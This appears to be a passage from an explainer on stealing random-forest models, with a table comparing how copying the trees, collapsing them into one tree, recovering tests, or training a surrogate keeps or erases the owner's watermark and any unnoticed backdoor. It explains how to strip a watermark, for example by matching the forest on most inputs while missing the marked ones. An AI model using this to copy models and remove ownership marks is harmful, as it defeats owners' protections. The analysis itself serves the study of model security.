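The hardness of extracting rules does not prevent any of these thefts, because the thief only has to copy each tree's tests and leaves. The thief can ignore the enormous number of joint paths, just as the owner does when using the forest. The stolen forest still follows every rule that the original does, including any backdoor that neither the owner nor the thief has noticed.

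It does not ensure that a watermark survives either. That depends on the kind of copy:

| Thief's copy | Rules the ensemble obeys | Watermark in the trees' votes | Watermark in the final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original trees | kept | kept | kept |
| One tree with the same label on every input | kept | lost | kept |
| Recovered tests with estimated leaves | depends on the estimates | probably lost | depends on the estimates |
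| New model trained on the original's answers | may lose rare ones | lost | may be lost |

An exact copy made from counterfactuals would be a single tree, with no separate votes to compare with a bit string, so it would erase the forest watermark even if the thief never knew the watermark existed. A thief who already has the forest could get the same result without any queries by building a born-again tree, if the forest is small enough. For a larger forest, the thief could train a new model on the stolen forest's predictions. If the new model matched the forest on 98% of inputs, it would satisfy most customers, and the other 2% could include every marked input.

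The owner's secret is hard to find only for a thief who wants to keep the original trees and correct their behaviour on the secret inputs. Such a thief would have to distinguish the errors the owner planted from the trees' accidental ones.

A thief who copies the forest as a single tree may know more about its rules than the owner does, because each leaf of the copy is a proven rule. The owner's service did the difficult computation for the thief each time it searched a region for a counterfactual and found none.
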